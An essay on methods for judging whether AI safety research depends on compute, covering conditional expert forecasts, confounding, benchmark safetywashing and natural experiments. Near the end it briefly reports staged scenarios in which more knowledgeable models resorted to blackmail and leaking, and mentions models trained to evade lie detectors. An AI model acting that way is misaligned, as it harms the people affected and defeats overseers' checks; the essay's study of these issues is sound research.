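A conditional forecast is a probability for one event, assuming that another happens. An expert might give the probability that a safety technique will succeed by 2030 if compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the probability if it doesn't. Later events can help check these answers, unlike answers to questions about an imagined past.

Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study that used this approach for employment. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). On average, the economists gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. In that scenario, they expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with about 61.9% now. In a similar study of AI safety, researchers could ask experts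 what safety techniques they expect under different chip prices.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month for LEAP, the panel it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. Even 40% is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

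### Cross-impact analysis

Dependence usually involves more than two events. Cheaper compute might help safety researchers only if developers also publish model weights, and publication might itself depend on the price of compute. Cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward published in 1968, is a way of combining many such judgements:

1. List the events that matter, such as cheaper compute, the release of a strong open model, and the success of a safety technique.
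2. Ask experts for the probability of each event.
3. Ask how each event, if it happened, would change the probability of each of the others.
4. Check that the answers are consistent, and ask the experts to revise any that aren't.
5. Simulate many possible futures. The computer picks an event, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the other events, and continues until it has settled them all. The share of simulated futures that contain an event is its estimated probability.

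Suppose an expert gives a 0.6 probability that compute will become ten times cheaper. She thinks a safety technique has a 0.5 chance of succeeding if it does and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability for the technique must then be

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

If she gives an overall probability of 0.55, her answers are inconsistent whatever she believes about chip prices, because the overall figure is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.3 and must lie between them. An answer of 0.35 is within that range, but it fits only if cheaper compute has a probability of 0.25, not 0.6.

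The analyst can also reverse the question and ask how likely it is that compute became cheaper if the technique succeeds. The answer should be 0.30 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71. If the expert says 0.5, at least one of her numbers has to change. Passing these checks doesn't make her forecasts accurate, because someone who knows nothing about chips or AI safety can still give consistent numbers.

With two events, a simulation only reproduces the 0.42. With ten, the experts have to give 10 initial probabilities and 90 answers about how one event affects another. Even those don't cover all 1,024 ways ten events can combine. For example, cheaper compute and open weights might each do little alone but a lot together. The analyst needs a rule to fill in the missing combinations, so the results depend partly on that rule.

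In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) include cross-impact analysis among ten techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries. They encourage companies to use it but recommend the simpler Delphi technique more strongly. They also cite a 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues that used cross-impact analysis to build scenarios for the future of AI.

### Why a difference of 0.2 may not be an effect

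The formula can be used to predict a policy's effect only if cheaper compute causes the difference between 0.5 and 0.3. On that assumption, a subsidy that raised the probability of cheaper compute from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the technique's probability from 0.42 to 0.48.

Suppose the expert was really thinking about an investment boom in AI. A boom would pay for new chip factories, which would make compute cheaper, and would separately give safety researchers more money for staff. The table shows how often the technique succeeds in 100 futures that she considers equally likely.

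| | Compute becomes ten times cheaper | Compute doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Investment boom | 27 of 45 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| No boom | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All futures | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Her two conditional forecasts are still 0.5 and 0.3, and both are correct. But once we know whether there is a boom, the price of compute makes no difference to the probability that safety research succeeds. A boom both lowers the price of compute and helps safety research succeed, so subsidising chips without a boom would not help the research.

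Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) uses elections to illustrate the same problem. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad afterwards. The forecast "if the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" could then be right even if their victory did the economy no harm. One remedy is to include the other variables in the question, as the table does for the boom. People would find it exhausting to forecast 1,024 combinations, but an AI forecaster could do so fairly cheaply. At least one company is trying something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

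Controlling for more variables can also hide a real effect. If cheaper compute leads more developers to publish model weights, some of its benefit to safety research comes through those weights. Comparing only futures with the same number of published models would leave that benefit out. The expert therefore has to say which events she thinks cause which, as well as how likely they are.

### What counts as success

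Experts can give different probabilities because they are imagining different events. One might count a lie detector as successful if it works on a benchmark, while another might require it to work on a strong model trained to evade it. If the first gives a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.1, the average of 0.35 isn't a good estimate for either event.

Even a careful definition can be hard to check. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked how likely it was that users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. They defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal decision process in a way humans can understand. About 61% of respondents gave this a probability below 40%. But in 2028 somebody will have to decide whether an explanation is correct, and interpretability researchers may disagree.

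"Cheaper compute" needs a definition too. In 2026 the price of renting an H100 rose even though newer chips had delivered more performance per dollar, so two experts could agree on all the prices and still disagree about whether compute had become cheaper.

Researchers can define terms using measurable quantities. To compare a newer model with an older one, METR (2025) defined "effective compute" as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. The developers would have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the newer model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

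A forecasting survey can also start with an open question. LEAP's organisers had panelists list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey, according to a reply under *Introducing LEAP*. Safety researchers could likewise list the outside advances they are waiting for, which would make the survey's designers less likely to overlook an important one.

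### Favouring one's own bottleneck

In the CSET survey, the people who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. They were also more likely to say that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade and would do so over the next. Perhaps they were right, since they work where compute matters most. But they could also have been generalising from their own projects to the whole field, and they had the most to gain from a government programme to supply processors.

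When groups of experts disagree, a survey's average depends heavily on how many of each group respond. Suppose evaluation researchers think cheaper compute would raise a technique's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and theorists think it would raise it by 2. A survey of 80 evaluation researchers and 20 theorists would find an average of 16.4 points. With 20 evaluation researchers and 80 theorists, the average would be 5.6, even though each group's opinion is the same in both surveys. Reporting each group separately solves this problem, but it doesn't show whether either group is right.

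Forcing respondents to choose between inputs also helps, because it stops them from calling everything important. When CSET asked about a doubled budget, the answers separated talent from compute more clearly than the ratings did. The evidence for this remedy is limited, because nobody has checked whether people who answer such questions go on to do better research with the money.

Another way to address the problem is the Delphi technique, in which experts typically answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. A theorist might learn from the summary why evaluation researchers need so many runs. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the technique, but they reviewed existing practice and did not test whether it makes forecasts about AI more accurate. The technique also tends to bring experts' answers closer together, which doesn't help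 if most of them are wrong in the same direction.

### Answers that move with the wording

AI Impacts gave different versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups. When it asked in 2016 how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 40. When it asked for the probability of this happening within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The change of wording lowered the probability at 40 years from 50% to 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points, which is as much as cheaper compute adds in the cross-impact example.

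The effect persisted in 2023. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a date, their answers implied an even chance within 17 years. When they were given dates and asked for probabilities, their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but on full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be about 70 years later. Both questions had precise definitions, which suggests that clear definitions alone don't prevent the problem.

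Randomising the wording shows how much it affects the answers, but not which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave the date and probability versions equal weight. For questions about dependence, a survey should at least use the same wording for both conditions. If it asks for a date when compute is cheap and a probability when it is expensive, the difference between the answers could come entirely from the format. A survey could also include an outside advance that should be irrelevant to safety research. If experts say it would help by 10 points, a 15-point effect from cheaper compute would be much less convincing.

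### Slow updating and track records

Recent forecasts about AI show that experts can be badly wrong even when the question is clear. In late 2025, the median expert in the LEAP survey predicted that the best AI model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

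The size of that error is uncertain because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, whereas GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the 2026 forecast was wrong by about three problems. But the Institute had also reported underestimates on three other benchmarks in a September 2025 paper.

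The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. LEAP asked experts to predict the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December arrived in under three weeks.

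Experts have changed their long-term views only slightly. In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked the same people to rate, on a ten-level scale, how much AI would affect society by 2040. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Almost three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. They may have been slow to update, but those who already expected AI to be as important as electricity may have had little reason to change their minds. The near-term benchmark forecasts are better evidence of error because we know the results.

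Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

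Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress by a wider margin. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable parts of AI progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. They were grading their own organisation's forecast, though they did report that it was too fast.

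These errors aren't independent. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a single mistake about the overall pace could make dozens of forecasts wrong. Some forecasting researchers therefore see the record as a run of bad luck and expect forecasts to become more accurate again. Others think the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly doesn't suit AI.

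Experts who underestimate AI progress could still be right about how much safety research depends on compute. If both probabilities in the example are 0.1 too low, the difference between them is still 0.2. If the expert underestimates only what AI agents could do for safety research with cheap compute, the true difference is larger than 0.2, and if she underestimates only what researchers could do without it, the true difference is smaller. The benchmark results don't show which of these mistakes experts make.

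Giving more weight to people with good records might improve forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the most accurate LEAP panelists. But 18 months of unusually fast progress will improve the records of people who tend to predict fast progress, and company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict it. People who forecast coding benchmarks accurately may not be as accurate about chip prices and interpretability.

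### Testing whether experts can judge dependence

Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, we can compare the forecast of 0.5 with what happens, but we never learn what would have happened if the price hadn't fallen. Asking about 50 safety techniques doesn't solve this, because the same chip prices apply to all 50. We could find out whether about half succeed, but not whether 30% would have succeeded without the price drop.

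The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it many times to measure the true effect, then compare that with a forecaster's prediction. A forecaster who can't separate cause from correlation in a game is unlikely to do so for AI safety, although success in a game wouldn't guarantee success in the real world.

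The immediate purpose is to test AI forecasters, which according to Astral Codex Ten now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Institute tested them on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. They have probably improved since, but the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted still considered them worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The Institute expects to have a better measure within a few months.

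A funder could also test human experts on a question closer to safety research. Before a randomised trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose, it could ask them how much more the projects with extra compute would achieve than the rest. The trial would show results both with and without the extra compute, whereas a worldwide fall in chip prices would show only one outcome, so the funder would learn which experts had judged the difference well.

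## How to tell real dependence from growth that all fields share

Patents, citations and expert forecasts can make AI safety research look dependent on a field that merely grew at the same time. The outputs researchers count, such as papers and test scores, may also fail to measure progress in safety.

### Two series that only look connected

The table compares the number of AI safety papers with sales of electric bicycles. All the numbers are invented, and neither series affects the other. Paper counts grow by an average of 40% a year and bicycle sales by 60%.

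| Year | Safety papers | Growth | Bicycles sold | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 130 | 30% | 160 | 60% |
| 2 | 195 | 50% | 272 | 70% |
| 3 | 273 | 40% | 435 | 60% |
| 4 | 410 | 50% | 653 | 50% |
| 5 | 532 | 30% | 1,044 | 60% |

A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The yearly totals have a correlation of 0.99 because both series keep rising. The yearly growth rates have a correlation of 0. Papers grew by 50% both in year 2, when bicycle sales grew fastest, and in year 4, when bicycle sales grew most slowly, so the two years cancel out.

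Comparing growth rates removes much of the false appearance of dependence, but not all of it. If a booming economy had added 20 percentage points to both growth rates in year 2, their correlation would be 0.71. With only five growth rates each, two unrelated series will also show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. The method can miss real dependence too. If safety researchers take two years to turn cheaper chips into papers, the two fields' growth rates in the same year will look unrelated.

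### What makes safety research and its inputs grow together

In AI, at least three common causes contribute to growth in both safety research and computing. Investment pays for both chip factories and safety staff, as in the forecaster's example. Public attention brings students and grants into safety research and customers to AI services, whose providers then need more processors. The release of a stronger model gives safety researchers new behaviour to study and businesses a reason to rent computing power.

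Researchers can partly correct for shared growth by comparing each field with the average for all fields in the same year. If safety papers grow by 40% while AI papers as a whole grow by 30%, only the extra 10 points need explaining. This removes the effect of a boom that lifts every field equally, but not of one that lifts chips and safety research more than the rest, as the release of ChatGPT may well have done. The forecasts from patent networks have the same weakness. To separate dependence from shared growth more fully, researchers need a change in one field's inputs that none of these common causes produced.

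### How economists used tax changes

A firm's research can help other firms that work on similar technology and hurt rivals that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using many years of data on US firms.

A scientific breakthrough could lead a whole group of firms to spend more on research and also make them all more productive, even if none of them learned anything from the others. Checking only whether firms do better when their technological neighbours spend more on research would therefore be misleading. Bloom and his co-authors instead used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. When a tax change makes research cheaper for some firms, they do more of it for a reason unrelated to any breakthrough. If their neighbours then do better, spillovers are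 a much more likely explanation.

Economists call such a tax change an instrument. In the simplest case,

effect of research = change in the outcome due to the tax ÷ change in research due to the tax

If a tax change led a firm's neighbours to do 10% more research and the firm's own output rose by 2%, the elasticity would be about 0.2. The calculation works only if the tax change altered research spending and affected the firm's output in no other way. A state that cut taxes on research while building better roads would break the second condition.

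Bloom and colleagues found that the benefits of a firm's research to firms working on similar technologies outweighed the harm to its rivals, and estimated that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data by 15 years, to 2015, and found spillovers of broadly similar size. This is good evidence that spillovers between firms are real and large, but it covers US firms in general and gives no figure for AI safety.

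### Finding a similar change for compute

A sudden rise in the price of renting processors could serve the same purpose as the tax change, but only if its cause lies outside AI. The 2026 rises mostly don't meet this condition, because demand for AI services drove them and the same boom may also have brought money and staff to safety research.

Cryptocurrency mining is a more promising cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* describes a preprint on Pearl, a cryptocurrency that set off a rush for graphics processors. Rental costs rose by 38%. Safety teams didn't cause the increase, so a drop in their output soon afterwards would be some evidence of real dependence. But Pearl's promoters marketed mining as useful AI computation, so enthusiasm for AI may have contributed to the rush. A researcher would also have to check that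 rents rose for the chips safety teams use.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so another possible test is to compare compute-heavy research in China with similar research elsewhere. However, *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese AI companies were still obtaining restricted chips, and that Chinese laboratories had used better training software to build leading models on weaker, unrestricted chips. If the controls barely reduced a laboratory's compute, we can learn little from unchanged output about whether compute matters.

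The improvements in software raise a different problem, because scarcity may have caused some of them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that, if DeepSeek's claims about its training costs are accurate, scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to make innovations that their better-supplied American counterparts were not making. The comparison would then measure the effect of scarcity after people had adapted to it. That could help a government considering a long-lasting restriction, but it would understate the effect of a price rise lasting a few months.

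Grants offer the cleanest comparison. Suppose a computing programme scores applications from 0 to 100 and funds every project that gets at least 70. Projects with 69 and 71 points should be about equally good, so a large difference in their later results probably comes from the compute. If teams just above the line publish an average of 0.75 papers and those just below 0.60, the grant appears to add 0.15. If a third of the rejected teams found similar computing elsewhere, the two groups would differ in access by only two-thirds, so the effect of having the compute would be 0.15 ÷ ⅔, or about 0.23 papers.

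This design fails if reviewers raise the scores of favoured projects to put them above the cut-off. It also doesn't measure the effect of extra compute on the strongest applications, which might gain much more from it. Few safety programmes are large enough to have many projects near the cut-off.

### A worked before-and-after comparison

If the rental price of processors rises sharply for a reason unrelated to AI, a researcher can count safety papers in the year before and the year after, separating work that needs a lot of compute from theoretical work.

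| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-heavy papers | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Theoretical papers | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Looking only at the compute-heavy papers suggests that the price rise cost 10 papers. But theoretical work grew by 10, and compute-heavy work might have done the same at the old price. The estimated effect is therefore

(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Compute-heavy teams produced 18% fewer papers than the expected 110. If they also used 40% less compute than they otherwise would have, the elasticity of output with respect to compute is about 0.45 (18 ÷ 40).

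The estimate assumes that both kinds of research would have grown equally without the price rise. If interpretability was growing rapidly and compute-heavy work would have reached 130 papers without the price rise, the true effect is −40. Data from several earlier years would help, because two groups that had grown equally for five years are more likely to have continued to do so.

The comparison also assumes that the price rise had no effect on theory. Researchers who can't afford processors may turn to theoretical questions instead, and the comparison then counts each of them twice, once as a missing compute-heavy paper and once as an extra theoretical one. If 5 of the 110 theoretical papers came from such researchers, there would have been only 105 without the price rise, and the loss of compute-heavy papers would be 15.

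The comparison works only if nothing else affects just one of the groups at the same time. A new grant programme for theorists would make the price rise look more harmful than it was, and the release of a good open-weight model would make it look less harmful. The effect may also take time to appear, because many papers published in the year after a price rise rely on experiments from the year before, and teams with long contracts may not pay the new price until those contracts end.

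Even if every assumption holds, these counts are too small to give strong evidence of an effect. If papers appear independently of one another, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, and the standard error of the estimated effect is √(100 + 90 + 100 + 110) = 20. The estimate is only one standard error from zero. With sixteen times as many papers and the same percentage changes, it would be four standard errors from zero.

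### What studies of research output have found

Large studies of compute and AI research mostly report associations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. For the 5,360 that gave both the type and number of graphics processors, they estimated compute by multiplying the number of processors by their peak speed. They then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for other differences.

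Among papers from 2020 to 2023, using ten times the processing power was associated with ranking 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Adding processing power to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citations. The top fifth of papers by processing power used at least 84% of the total each year but received no more than 32% of the citations.

These results don't show that compute has little effect. Chen and colleagues had no data on how long the processors ran, and teams with too little compute may never have finished a paper to include. The association could also overstate the effect of compute, since well-equipped laboratories may attract more readers for other reasons. Hao and colleagues found that citations of foundation-model research correlated only modestly with the number of processors and more strongly with total processing power. Chen's team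 found that the number of processors was a more consistent predictor than newer hardware, so the two studies disagree on which aspect of compute matters.

A natural experiment on another input to research, international collaboration, gives a clearer answer. In 2018 the US government's China Initiative made collaboration between American and Chinese researchers harder. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the policy reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6%. The study covers science in general, but it shows that this kind of comparison can work for research output. A similar study of chip export controls could be misleading, because lost collaborations could reduce Chinese output even if compute had no effect.

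### When a safety score measures capability

All these comparisons need a measure of output, but a count of safety papers doesn't show whether AI systems became safer. Scores on safety benchmarks, which look like a more direct measure, can rise just because a model has become more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
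2. They combined the scores into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.
3. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.
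5. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
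| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues call presenting gains in capability as progress in safety "safetywashing".

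The way a benchmark calculates its score can produce the correlation. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a model is right with probability P and always states confidence c, its expected score is

(P − c)² + P × (1 − P)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. An overconfident model that assigns 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets a much better score of 0.10. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

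### Objections and later tests

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the paper, argued that a common cause could also explain the correlations between capability and safety benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have probably also used more safety research in training them, so both scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the correlations don't show causation and may change with the choice of models, but he defended them as a starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

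Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. If each more capable model scores higher, but all the scores fall between 50.1 and 50.9, the rank correlation is still 1. No developer could advertise so small a gain as a breakthrough, and the effect of a good safety technique would still stand out.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still measure a real improvement. Models may repeat fewer misconceptions as they learn more, which is good for their users. But we can't use the benchmark to tell whether safety research caused the improvement.

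Later work supports the warning but shows a more complicated pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, this relation was strongly negative. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

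One bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, a passage might say that Maria and John go to the gym, and the question might ask who is strong. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

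For AI agents, the relation between safety and general capability depends heavily on which score is used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would get a main score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

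Wang and colleagues also give a real example of a pattern that came from too little data. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

In staged scenarios about blackmail and leaking, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, also reports preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Making models more capable can therefore raise some safety scores and lower others.

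### Did more compute produce more safety?

Suppose a company gives its safety team more compute, and its next model scores 73 on a truthfulness benchmark, up from 50. The new model is also larger and two units more capable, and across other models, scores on the benchmark rise by 10 points for each unit of capability. Capability alone therefore predicts a score of 70, which leaves only 3 of the 23 points that the safety team's extra compute might explain.

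Those 3 points could still be noise. They could also understate the benefit of safety research, because if other developers improved their safety training as their models became more capable, the 10 points per unit already include some of that benefit.

In a randomised trial of extra compute, it is better for every team to work on the same model, and a separate test could reject methods that reduce general ability. A difference between the teams with and without the extra compute would then show its effect on safety research. Ren and colleagues caution that norms such as keeping the model fixed have been weak, so a funder would need to make using the same model a condition of the grant.

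The choice of benchmark can even reverse the correlation between compute and safety. Models trained with more compute were safer as measured by TruthfulQA, but less safe as measured by sycophancy or knowledge of biological weapons. None of these correlations shows whether more compute helped safety researchers find better methods.

### Combining measures with different errors

No single measure avoids all these problems, but combining several can help if their errors have different causes. Suppose three estimates of the effect of compute each have a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 5.8. Averaging helps much less if most of each error comes from a shared source, such as an investment boom. If each estimate has a shared error of 8 and a separate error of 6, its typical error is still 10 (√(8² + 6²)), but the average has a typical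 error of 8.7.

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske published a method that psychologists use to find shared errors. They measure several traits with several methods, then check whether results agree because they concern the same trait or merely because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues adapted this to AI by comparing benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept being measured did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent benchmarks would.

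To study a rise in processor rental prices, a researcher could combine processor logs, results on a fixed model and interviews with the teams. Each source has limits, since logs can't show how much compute a team needed, benchmarks may track the wrong quantity, and people may exaggerate their own bottleneck. But suppose teams whose contracts had expired used fewer processor-hours, achieved smaller improvements on the fixed model and reported cancelling experiments, while teams with long contracts did none of these things. Neither an investment boom nor a flawed benchmark would easily explain that pattern.

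Disagreement can be useful too. If processor-hours fell but the results didn't, the teams may have found more efficient methods or had more compute than they needed. The interviews could help distinguish these explanations.

The researcher should write down the expected pattern before looking at the data. If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.
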